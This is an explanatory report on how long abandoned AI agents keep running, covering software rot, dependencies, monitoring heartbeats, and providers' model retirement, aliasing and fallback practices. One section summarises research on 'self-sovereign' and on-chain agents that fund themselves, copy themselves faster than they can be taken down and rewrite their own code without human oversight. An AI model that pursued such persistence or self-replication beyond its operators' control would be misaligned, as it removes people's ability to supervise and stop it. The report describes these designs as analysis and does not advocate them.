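# How long an abandoned AI agent keeps working: software rot and model retirement

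## What an agent depends on and what counts as its end

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out with tools, such as a web browser or an email account. People often set agents to run on a schedule, every morning or every ten minutes, and some of those people later lose interest, change jobs or die. If nobody switches the agent off, it becomes an abandoned agent, one that keeps running without anyone maintaining or supervising it. How long it lasts depends mostly on things outside its own code: the model, the websites it reads, the services it posts to and the computer it runs on. Most of these belong to somebody else, and any of them can change or end. The practical question is whether anyone can rely on such changes to stop abandoned agents, and how soon.

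### One morning's run

Suppose a woman wants to hear about building work on her street. Her town council publishes planning notices on a web page, so she writes a small agent that reads the page at seven each morning, asks a model whether any notice concerns the street, and posts the result in a neighbours' chat group. It runs on a computer at her office. Then she changes jobs and forgets about it.

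The computer has to be on at seven o'clock, which takes electricity, a working disk and an operating system whose scheduler starts the program on time. This program is the scaffold, the ordinary code around the model: the loop, the memory files and the connections to tools. The scaffold needs its programming language and a few dozen libraries of other people's code. It opens a settings file containing the page's address, the name of a model and some secret keys, and a memory file listing the notices it has already reported.

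Next it fetches the council's page. The network has to translate the address into the location of a server, and the server has to present a certificate, a signed file that proves its identity and has an expiry date. The office computer checks the certificate against a stored list of trusted issuers, whose own certificates also expire. Both machines must support the same version of the protocol that encrypts the connection. The page must still exist and carry planning notices.

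The scaffold now sends the text to the model. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers and receives requests through the provider's API, the agreed form in which one program sends requests to another. The provider answers only if the account is in credit, the key is valid and the provider still serves the model named in the settings file. Providers retire old models, usually on announced dates. The operator of a self-hosted agent instead downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody may copy, and runs it on a machine she owns or rents. This agent needs the model file, a program to run it and enough memory, usually on a graphics processor.

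The model may request a document attached to one of the notices. The scaffold opens the document with a tool, possibly one provided by an MCP server, a service that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The scaffold sends the contents back to the model, and the loop repeats until the model produces a message for the neighbours. Posting the message requires a working chat service, an access token that the service still accepts, and a chat group that still exists. Finally, the scaffold adds a line to its memory file, which needs free disk space.

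### Software rot

Any of those steps can fail even if the agent's code stays the same. Programmers call this software rot, the loss of function in unchanged software when its surroundings change. The Jargon File's *bit rot* entry, in a glossary of programmers' slang, jokingly describes it as a disease in which unused programs stop working although "nothing has changed", as if their bits decayed like radioactive atoms. Physical damage of that kind does happen, but it is rare. The usual cause is a change in the surroundings, as in an example from FOLDOC's *software rot* (2002), an entry in an online dictionary of computing. A programmer at MIT altered the hardware of a PDP-6 computer to double the speed of one instruction, and a music program that depended on the old timing then played out of tune. To fix it, someone had to write a routine that measured the machine's speed at the start and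 corrected for it.

*Software Aging* (Parnas, 1994) describes two ways that software ages. "Lack of movement" happens when owners don't update software as needs change. "Ignorant surgery" is the damage done by people who modify a program without understanding its design. Later writers similarly distinguish dormant rot, in software that nobody is using, from active rot, in software that people keep changing.

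An abandoned agent doesn't fit very well as either dormant software or software that people keep modifying. Nobody modifies it, so it avoids what Parnas calls "ignorant surgery", apart from automatic updates and the agent's changes to its own files. But it runs every day, so it meets each change in its surroundings on the day the change arrives. Parnas's other cause of aging, "lack of movement", is largely about disappointed users. He wrote that his first program, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find a Bendix computer to run it on, but that nobody would want it. An abandoned agent can keep running even if nobody wants it, but it still needs a compatible system to run on.

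Parnas also described a third problem, which he called "kidney failure", in which a program fails to release memory or its files grow until the machine slows down. He thought this was easier to cure than true ageing, because someone can clean up the files and fix the routine. Nobody is there to do that on the office computer, so a log file that grows a little each morning could end the agent even if nothing outside it changes.

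### Stopped, useless or wrong

"Stops working" covers three outcomes. In the first, the process stops, perhaps because the office computer's disk fails or the new tenants unplug it, and the agent doesn't run at seven the next morning.

In the second, the process runs but can do nothing useful. If the provider has retired the model, for example, the scaffold still starts on time each day, fetches the notices, sends its request, gets an error, logs it and exits. The agent is more or less harmless, but it is also intact. If the provider began accepting the old model name again, the next morning's post would go out as usual.

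The third outcome is silent degradation, in which the agent keeps running while its work gets worse, without showing an error. For example, the council might redesign its website so that the old address leads to a page of general news. The page loads and the model reads it, so the agent may tell the neighbours every morning for a year that no planning notice concerns their street, whether or not that is true.

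Only the first outcome is easy to detect from outside. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for reporting the state of agents, assumes that a failed agent cannot be relied on to announce its own failure, so it has each agent send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, at an interval the agent declares in advance. After 2.5 intervals of silence, a server marks the agent as unreachable and notifies whoever is watching. The specification deals separately with agents that hang but keep reporting. A heartbeat does not show whether the agent's work is any good, and when an agent has been abandoned, nobody is there to receive the notification.

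Silent degradation can also begin inside the agent. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) put agents with ten kinds of memory through simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions and tested at intervals what they could still recall. The simplest of these memories keeps the whole history and searches it for relevant passages. It loses nothing, but accuracy on facts that had never changed still fell by 37 percentage points between session 8 and session 50 (about seven weeks in, at one session a day), because similar entries crowded out the right one. With one model, gpt-4o-mini, the agent rarely said that it could not find the answer and increasingly gave a value belonging to someone else. Its silence was partly due to the test, which asked for a bare value and so discouraged admitting ignorance. Replacing the model at session 30 further harmed some memories. One that continually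 rewrites itself lost an extra 64 percentage points of its stored facts in one test, while the searchable histories lost none.

It makes sense to count the first two outcomes as ends, although the second is sometimes reversible, and to treat silent degradation as continued operation. For the neighbours, the agent ended on the day the council's page moved. But for anyone worried about unsupervised programs spending money and posting messages, an agent that works badly is still running, and may be worse than one that works well.

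### Known dates and random failures

Some dependencies have a fixed end date, known in advance, while others fail at unpredictable times. The planning agent has both kinds.

| Dependency | How it can end | Date known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Power, network and machine | Disk failure, disconnection, disposal | No |
| Operating system and libraries | An update breaks the scaffold | Rarely |
| Hosted model | The provider retires it | Usually, once announced |
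| Self-hosted model | The hardware or the program running it fails | No |
| Web pages | Removal, redesign, blocking of automated visitors | No |
| Tools, MCP servers and the chat service | Closure, or a change to the form of requests | Sometimes |
| Certificates | Expiry without renewal | Yes |
| Keys, tokens and payment | Expiry, cancellation, an empty account | Often |
| Memory and log files | Full disk, crowded or stale records | No |

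A fixed date calls for a calendar. The chance that the dependency still works is unaffected by that date until it arrives, and drops to zero when it does. Random failures call for a rate. If a dependency that works now has the same chance of failing in every week or year to come, whatever its age, then the probability that it still works after time t is

S(t) = exp(−rt)

where r is the failure rate, the chance of failure per unit of time. Setting S(t) to one half gives the half-life, the time after which half of a large group will have failed:

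half-life = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

If council web pages fail at a hypothetical rate of 0.1 per year, their half-life is 0.693 / 0.1, or about 6.9 years. The chance that a particular page survives three years is exp(−0.3), or about 74%.

Assuming a constant rate is a simplification, because disks wear out and an old disk is more likely to fail than one in mid-life. Some agents can also run well past their half-life. Of a thousand agents with a half-life of one year, about one would still be running after ten years, and of a million, about a thousand would.

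### Decay or bankruptcy

The claim to test is that decay limits the life of abandoned agents, because an agent lasts only until the first of its essential parts fails, unless it can repair itself or find a substitute. An agent has many such parts, and other people control many of them, so the first failure should not take very long.

Hu and Fangting (2026), by contrast, argue in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* that an on-chain agent "can only go bankrupt". Such an agent keeps its money and identity on a blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of independent computers copy, and buys its computing from decentralised markets that accept payment from software. No single company can close its account. If its owner dies, the ledger doesn't record the death, and the agent goes on trading and paying its bills. They say it stops running when its wallet is empty, and anyone can restart it by adding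 money, even decades later. Hu and Fangting cite Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and issue tokens to fund themselves.

Their paper is speculative design, not measurement. It centres on a fictional technical standard dated 2035, and Hu and Fangting developed the scenario by playing attackers and defenders in dialogue with language models. They are right that an empty account is a reversible failure, but money is only one of the dependencies in the table. The ledger preserves the agent's record, but a payment in 2046 revives the agent only if something still exists that will take the payment and run the model. Hu and Fangting themselves remark that models are "deprecated and swapped" and that agents drift once nobody monitors them.

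A record can exist without a working agent. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined about 173,000 agents registered on three blockchains under the ERC-8004 standard. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one service endpoint, an address where clients could reach the agent. These percentages don't indicate how long agents last, because most entries were placeholders that had never become active agents.

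The stronger version of the opposing view concerns agents that can do more than pay their own bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent AI system that plans and acts without ongoing human participation or real-time oversight, earns and spends its own funds to keep running, can move or copy itself between computers, and adapts its behaviour and tools when conditions change. The paper sets out four levels on the path to such a system. At level 1, an agent depends on a human sponsor. At level 2, its expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, tools, cloud computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. At level 3, it also copies itself faster than others can take the copies down, and at level 4 it can rewrite its own strategies and code as well.

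The planning agent is at level 1, since its sponsor still pays for it but has forgotten that she does. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional calls the cost of computing the only intrinsic limit on how far self-sovereign agents can multiply. Qu and colleagues more carefully include adaptation in the definition, because platforms change their policies and APIs evolve, so a wealthy agent that could not adapt would still eventually stop working. As of April 2026, they found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods.

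### What anyone has measured

Nobody seems to have measured how long abandoned AI agents last. The closest figure for agents comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments from 15,083 accounts over the site's first twelve days and found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last observed action. This figure measures only posting, so an agent that posted twice and stopped may still have been running elsewhere with an attentive owner. The site's checks were also too weak to establish that every account belonged to an agent.

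Abandoned software in general is better documented, though the example here was malicious and involved no AI. The Conficker worm began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected machine tried every day to contact the worm's controllers at a changing list of web addresses. Defenders took over those addresses and logged the attempts, and the controllers abandoned the worm. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used almost six years of these logs to track the infection in 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of that period. On all of them, the worm had reached the second of the three outcomes: it was still running and trying to contact its controllers, but achieving nothing.

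After its peak, the Conficker infection shrank by a roughly constant percentage each week, following the exponential curve given above. The median rate across countries was 0.009 per week, or 37% a year, for a half-life of about 77 weeks. In the slowest countries the rate was around 0.005, for a half-life of more than two and a half years. However, Asghari and colleagues were measuring how quickly people cleaned or replaced computers, not software rot. Conficker needed only a vulnerable Windows machine and an internet connection. It didn't depend on a model that a provider could retire, and nobody had to pay to keep it running.

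## Dating the retirement of a hosted model

Of all the dependencies of an abandoned agent, the hosted model is the one whose failure is easiest to date. Anyone who knows which model the agent calls, and through which company, can often name the day its requests will start to fail.

### Finding the date

The exact model name in the planning agent's settings file might be `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, one of Anthropic's Claude models. The digits at the end give the date of the snapshot, a frozen version of the model. Programmers call an exact name like this a pinned version. An undated name may be an alias, which the provider can point at a newer model, but it isn't always one, and recent Claude models, such as `claude-opus-4-8`, have no date in their names. Someone who can't open the settings file but can log in to the account can look for the model in a usage record that breaks requests down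 by key and model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes how to download this record.

The retirement date can also depend on who serves the model, because several companies may sell access to the same one and each can set its own dates. The address to which the scaffold sends its requests usually identifies the company. Anthropic's dates apply to its own API and to the services it operates on other companies' clouds. Amazon Bedrock and the Claude service that Google manages set their own dates.

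The remaining step is to look up the model on the right company's schedule. Anthropic sorts its models into four stages. An active model has full support, and a legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has announced its retirement and recommends a replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, has only three stages (active, deprecated and shutdown), while Microsoft, which sells many companies' models through its Azure cloud, has five. The labels are inconsistent between companies, and even within one. Some companies use "deprecation date" for the day requests stop working, and Microsoft's API marks a model "Deprecated" when it counts as retired in Microsoft's documentation. Looking for the date on which requests fail is safer than relying on the label.

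Anthropic gave notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. If the agent in the office was calling that snapshot directly from Anthropic, it has had no model since.

Many models have no announced date yet. For those, the schedule gives only a lower limit:

earliest retirement = the later of (published "not sooner than" date) and (today + minimum notice)

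Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model that would suit the planning agent well. Its "not sooner than" date, 15 October 2026, passed without a retirement announcement. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, so as of 5 December 2026 the model could be retired no earlier than 3 February 2027. The two previous Haiku models lasted 16 and 25 months from their snapshot dates. A similar lifespan for Haiku 4.5 would mean retirement between February and November 2027, though this estimate rests on only two precedents.

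The earliest retirement date a provider gives can be a very poor forecast of the actual one. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in June 2023 the company expected to retire the first GPT-4 snapshot in June 2024 at the earliest, but it shut the model down in March 2026. Providers can also postpone dates that look firm. In September 2026, Google postponed the retirement of an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Microsoft, however, tells customers that it grants no extensions.

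After a model's retirement date, a request for it through the Claude API returns error 404, the usual web code for "not found". Microsoft's Azure returns 410, "Gone", which means that the model existed but won't be back. Google Cloud typically returns 404 for its own Gemini models. For Grok 4.1, an xAI model that it resold until August 2026, Google Cloud warned of error 400, which normally means that the request is badly formed. A person reading the log might mistake that error for a bug in the scaffold.

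### How much warning providers give

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It used to give more: six months for Claude 2 and Claude Sonnet 3, and slightly longer for Claude Opus 3. All five of its announcements in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days.

OpenAI's minimum notice before retiring a model depends on the type of model. Generally available models get at least six months. Image generators and specialised variants, such as versions tuned for coding or deep research, get at least three. A model with "preview" in its name may get only about two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

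OpenAI does not seem to have kept to these rules in October 2026. On 14 October it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, three months later. These are ordinary, generally available models, unlike the specialised variants in OpenAI's examples. The six-month minimum was already in OpenAI's policy that August. OpenAI had given the full six months' notice for the oldest GPT-4o snapshot in April and for GPT-5.1 two weeks before the October announcement. There may have been a safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice, but OpenAI gives none in its schedule. Anyone who used the minimum on the morning of 14 October to work out GPT-4o's earliest retirement date would have got April 2027, three months too late.

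Google's rules are looser. Google Cloud sets no minimum number of days between announcing a model's retirement and retiring it. It announces the date once the next stable version is out, and closes the old model to new users a month before retirement. On the Gemini API, its separate service for developers, Google gave users of Gemini 2.0 Flash 103 days' notice and users of Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days. Recently it has often sent requests for an old Gemini model to a newer one instead of refusing them, so the agent keeps running on a different model. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's change log, includes a notice of 2 November 2026 that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be redirected in this way from 1 December.

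When a model becomes generally available on Azure, Microsoft sets its retirement for 18 months later, or sooner for some models from other companies. After 12 months, it stops accepting new customers for the model. It emails existing customers at least 60 days before retirement, or 30 days for a preview model. Of the four companies' rules, Microsoft's are the most useful for dating an abandoned agent because the retirement date is known from the start. Microsoft can still withdraw a model early over a security or compliance problem.

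These warnings don't help an abandoned agent, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft email them to the customer, who has forgotten the agent or left the company. Restrictions on new customers don't stop an abandoned agent from working. In September 2026, for example, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. A program that has called the same model every morning for a year would keep access under a rule like that.

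### How long hosted models last

The table below gives the dates for 15 general-purpose models, excluding previews and specialised variants. The dates come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's schedules, OpenAI's record of past shutdowns, and the Gemini pages of Google Cloud and Google. Each model's lifetime starts at its snapshot date or, for Gemini, its release date. A snapshot can be a few weeks older than the public release, so some lifetimes are slightly overstated. Retirements after 5 December 2026 are scheduled.

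| Model | Snapshot or release | Notice | Retirement | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (second snapshot) | 13 Jun 2023 | 22 Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 Mar 2024 | 19 Feb 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 Jul 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 30 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 |
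| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (second snapshot) | 22 Oct 2024 | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 |
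| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 17 |

The median life is about 17 months overall, but 13 months for the seven Claude models and 21 for the seven from OpenAI.

The short lifetimes of the newest models in the table don't by themselves prove that lifetimes are shrinking, because the table lists only models with a retirement date. A model from November 2025 appears only if its provider has already decided to retire it, while longer-lived models of the same age are still active and therefore missing. One way to avoid this bias is to find the median lifetime of all models released in a given year, including those still running.

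Anthropic is retiring Claude models sooner after release than it used to. Its six snapshots from 2024 lasted a median of 16.5 months, and the median for its seven from 2025 will be 13 months. Of those seven, only Haiku 4.5 has no retirement date, and it has already outlasted the median, so its eventual date won't change the figure. Models' lifespans may not shrink much further, because Anthropic's "not sooner than" retirement dates now fall about a year after launch. For instance, it has said it won't retire Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July 2026, before 24 July 2027.

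OpenAI's schedule lists only the models it is retiring, so the same calculation doesn't work there. But its main general-purpose models all have end dates and can be compared with their successors. Their lifespans fall steeply, from 40 months for GPT-4 to 29 for GPT-4o and 16 for GPT-5.

Google and Microsoft now keep models available for longer. Google Cloud retired each version of Gemini 1.5 exactly a year after its release, but Gemini 2.0 Flash lasted 16 months and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran on the Gemini API for more than 17. In mid-2025 Microsoft promised only to keep a generally available model for at least 365 days, and it now sets the period at 18 months. Google's newest models are harder to classify. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and reported that eight weeks later it began sending all of that model's requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This report doesn't count that as a retirement,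 since the requests still get answers.

For a recent model with no announced retirement date, a reasonable first guess is 12 to 18 months after the model's release, regardless of when someone set up or abandoned the agent. An agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its release could have had 14 months of use from the model, while one built on it at the beginning of April 2026 had eight.

### Why providers retire models

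Old models take up computing capacity because a provider has to keep each one loaded on its own set of chips, however few people use it. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that the cost of keeping old models available is roughly proportional to their number. It also says in its schedule that it retires models to make room for new ones. Google likewise said it limited access to Gemini 2.5 to keep enough capacity for both old and new work.

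OpenAI has given other reasons. In September 2025 it said it was retiring a group of older models whose use was declining. In April 2026 it said removing old models would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose among the rest.

If falling use hastens retirement, abandoned agents can do little to delay it. Their requests count as use and bring in some money, but once most attentive customers have moved to something better, the old model mainly serves forgotten programs while occupying chips that a newer model could use.

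### Different dates for the same model

A company that hosts another company's model can retire it earlier or later than the developer does. *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* lists the models that Snowflake, a data-storage company, was removing from its own AI service. Snowflake kept Claude Sonnet 3.5 until 31 March 2026, five months after Anthropic had retired it. For OpenAI's o4-mini, Snowflake set an end date of 16 April 2026, six months before OpenAI's own.

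GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) set 31 July 2026 as Gemini 2.5 Pro's last day in Copilot, GitHub's programming assistant, four months before Google stopped running the model on the Gemini API. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to leave Azure on 14 October 2026, exactly 18 months after the model's snapshot date and three months before OpenAI's own shutdown date.

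A company can give different retirement information for the same model on different services. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer pointed out that Google listed no shutdown date for that model on the Gemini API but gave 20 October 2026 on Google Cloud. The developer was using a fine-tuned version, a copy of the model trained further on a customer's own examples, and couldn't tell whether it would stop working.

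OpenAI retires a fine-tuned model at the same time as its base model, so it will stop serving GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. Microsoft plans to run its customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 on Azure until 14 October 2027, a year after it retires the original there. An agent that uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 may therefore keep working nine months longer on Azure than on OpenAI's own API.

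### Access after retirement

OpenAI says that developers may in some cases be able to keep calling a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, meaning computers reserved for their own use, which they have to arrange with the sales team. This would help an abandoned agent only if someone had arranged it before leaving and the payments continued.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to the company, made an exception and kept it available to paying users of its chat website and, by request, to developers through the API. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and it has not promised to do the same for other models. An agent that was calling Opus 3 in January would still need somebody to request access for it.

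Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of its models, the trained parameters needed to run them, and to interviewing each model about its retirement. Its reasons include the loss to users and researchers, safety risks, and uncertainty about whether the models' welfare matters. Storing the weights doesn't keep a model available to answer requests, so for now it makes no difference to an agent. But Anthropic hopes eventually to make past models publicly available again. If it restored them under their old names, some agents that had been failing for years could start working again.

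Open-weight models are harder to withdraw completely, because several companies may host the same model and each can retire only its own copy. In July 2026 Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would stop serving 16 open models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and several from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. A developer could move an agent to another host by changing the address, the key and perhaps the model's name in the settings file, which might take ten minutes. But with no one to make that change, an abandoned agent would keep sending its requests to Google, even if other companies were still running the model.

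## When requests are moved to a newer model automatically

Some agents keep working after their original model is retired because the provider or an intermediary sends their requests to another model, without anyone editing the settings file. But the new model may reject a request that the old one accepted, so the change can also break an agent the day it happens.

### Azure's upgrade policies

On Azure, a customer creates a deployment, a named connection to one version of a model, and the scaffold sends its requests to that name. The customer can therefore get a different model without any change to the scaffold. Microsoft offers three policies for standard deployments:

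- **No automatic upgrade.** The deployment keeps its version until Microsoft retires it, and then returns errors.
- **Upgrade when the current version expires.** The deployment keeps its version until retirement, and then moves to the next available one.
- **Upgrade when there is a new default.** The deployment moves each time Microsoft makes a newer version the default, which may be long before the old one retires.

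The default upgrade policy matters most for an abandoned agent. In *Version update*, Gusain (2024) asked on Microsoft's forum whether models update automatically, and a Microsoft employee replied that the default setting upgrades the model whenever the default version changes. If that is still the default, an operator who never chose a policy has the one that upgrades most often.

Microsoft announces a new default at least two weeks ahead and warns that the model's behaviour and compatibility may change. If the new version isn't yet available in the customer's region, Microsoft's engineers install it there and upgrade the deployment anyway. But in Azure Government, the separate cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft doesn't upgrade a deployment if the new version isn't available for the same region and deployment type. Upgrades are also less certain for other companies' models. Meta's Llama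 3, 3.1 and 3.3, for example, each have a separate model name on Azure, and the available policies vary by provider.

Automatic upgrades can be much larger than Microsoft's own example, which goes from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to the November 2024 version. On 31 March 2026 Microsoft retired two older versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4o mini, on standard deployments. Kore.ai, whose customers build chatbots on such models, told them in *Generative AI and LLM Updates* (2026) that upgraded deployments were now running GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini. An agent abandoned in 2024 could have ended up on a model from November 2025.

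Kore.ai also told customers that deployments with upgrades switched off would move to the new models, but under Microsoft's rule they stop working. Microsoft's rule is probably the better guide. Anyone who can log in to the account can check a deployment's version and upgrade policy on its details page.

### Which aliases cross generations

Few aliases move requests from one generation of models to the next. The clearest examples are Google's, such as `gemini-flash-latest`, which always point to the newest model in a family. Basu Mallick, Lall and colleagues (2025) introduced these names in *Continuing to bring you our latest models*. They promised two weeks' notice by email before each change and warned that prices, rate limits and features might change too.

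This alias first pointed to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google switched it to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026, shut down the 2.5 preview on 17 February, and switched the alias to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. An agent with the 2.5 preview's exact name in its settings file would have failed on 17 February, while an agent using the alias had moved to another model four weeks earlier.

Google Cloud also has "auto-updated aliases", but each stays within one version number. The alias `gemini-2.0-flash` pointed to the snapshot `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, and Google shut down both names together on the Gemini API.

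OpenAI has both kinds of name. Its alias `chat-latest`, described in OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, points to the current Instant model in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved it to a newer snapshot on 7 October 2026 and recommends the GPT-6 models instead for programs in regular use. Most of OpenAI's undated names stay with one model. A developer's list in the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?* matched `gpt-4o` with its August 2024 snapshot and `gpt-4` with one from June 2023. When OpenAI retires a snapshot like these, it usually retires the undated name too. For example, it will shut down `gpt-5` and `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on the same day. Names containing "latest" can also be retired, and OpenAI scheduled `chatgpt-image-latest` for shutdown on 1 December.

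Anthropic's model names never redirect requests from one version to another. For models before Claude 4.6, an undated name points to the newest dated snapshot of that version. From Claude 4.6 onwards, it points to a single fixed snapshot, and Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that such names point to the latest model. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 under both its names, `claude-opus-4-5-20251101` and `claude-opus-4-5`, so leaving out the date would not keep an agent working longer.

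After Google retires a model, its exact name can become an alias for another model, as with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026 and pointed its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Since 8 October, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash, although Gemini 3.8 Flash was already available. Operators can't count on a redirect, because Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash without one four months earlier.

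### Routing services and fallback lists

A routing service accepts requests in one format and forwards them to many providers. Some let the customer supply a fallback list of other models to try if the first one fails. Apertis' *fallback models*, the documentation of one such service, lists timeouts, network problems and provider outages among the triggers. The service then tries the backup models in order until one responds. Retirement is permanent, while these failures are mostly temporary, so an operator would need to test whether retirement also triggers the fallback.

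A fallback list also ages. If it contains only pinned versions, and retirement does trigger the next attempt, then

last day with a working model = the latest retirement date on the list

Apertis' example request specifies GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Haiku 3 as backups. GPT-4 and Haiku 3 are no longer available, so anyone who copied that example and forgot about it would have at most one working model on the list.

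Apertis customers can attach the list to an access token instead of to each request, so that it applies to everything sent with that token. Someone reading the scaffold's settings file would then see one retired model and might wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped. A routing service may also have its own aliases. On its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* page, Cortecs offers the name `gemini-3-flash:latest`, which follows future releases in that series.

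Anthropic also has a feature called fallback, but it doesn't protect against model retirement. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API can retry a request on up to three other models if a safety filter declines it. Nothing else triggers the retry, so the API returns rate limit, overload and server errors directly to the scaffold.

### Requests that the new model rejects

The upgrade from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 on Azure broke some of the programs it was meant to keep running. Many scaffolds send the parameter `max_tokens`, which limits the length of the answer. GPT-4o accepted it, but the GPT-5 models require `max_completion_tokens` instead. Kore.ai warned customers that prompts with the old parameter would produce an error beginning "Unsupported parameter". A developer can fix this in a minute by changing one word. With no one to make that change, an abandoned agent's requests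 would all fail from the day of the upgrade, as if Microsoft had retired the model without a replacement.

Anthropic has removed three parameters, `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, which control how randomly the model chooses words. Programmers often set the temperature to zero for more consistent answers, and the planning agent's author might well have done so. In API version 2026-10-21, a request with any of the three returns error 400 on every model. But the scaffold sets the API version in a line sent with each request, and Anthropic promises in *API versions* to preserve existing inputs within a version, so the new version doesn't by itself break an old agent.

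The removed parameters can still stop an abandoned agent after a software update or a move to a newer model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the libraries it released on 21 October 2026 request the new API version by default. A scaffold that installs the newest library each time it starts would therefore begin to fail, even though its model was still available. Moving to Claude 4.7 or a later model could also stop the agent, because those models reject non-default values for these parameters even under earlier API versions. Anthropic doesn't redirect old model names, but a fallback list could send the agent to one of these newer models.

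Parameters are only part of the problem. Anthropic lists several ways in which code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5:

- The new model can reject the old setting for how long to reason before answering.
- It can reject a request in which the scaffold has written the first words of the answer itself.
- Its response can begin with a block of reasoning, which may confuse a scaffold that expects the answer first.
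- It divides the same text into more tokens, the small units by which providers measure text and charge for it, so a prompt close to a limit may no longer fit.

Moving from Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 breaks another common technique. Some scaffolds force the model to call a tool so that it returns an action instead of conversation. Sonnet 5.5 returns a 400 error for these requests.

Google has changed the format of requests and responses without retiring any model. On 6 May 2026 it announced that its Interactions API would return results under `steps` instead of `outputs`. The new format became the default on 26 May, and Google scheduled the old one for removal on 8 June, 33 days after the announcement. An abandoned scaffold that looked for `outputs` would no longer find the results, even if its model was still available.

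### Closed endpoints

A provider can also close an endpoint, the address within its API that handles one kind of request. OpenAI's Assistants API stored an agent's instructions on OpenAI's computers, so the scaffold only had to send an identifier. OpenAI shut the API down on 26 August 2026, according to its *Assistants migration guide*, and told developers to move to its newer Responses API. Developers can't move a scaffold written for the old endpoint just by changing the model name.

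Microsoft set the same retirement date for its own version of the Assistants API, according to Collab365's *Azure OpenAI retires Assistants API next week* (2026). Azure could therefore upgrade a deployment to a new model on schedule while an agent that relied on that API had no way of reaching it.

Shutting down an API that stores an agent's instructions is harder to reverse than retiring a model, because part of the agent may be gone. In the forum thread *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown*, a developer asked whether stored instructions could still be read. One reply said that the address for requests was no longer valid. Another suggested looking through old logs of requests and responses, if the developer had kept any.

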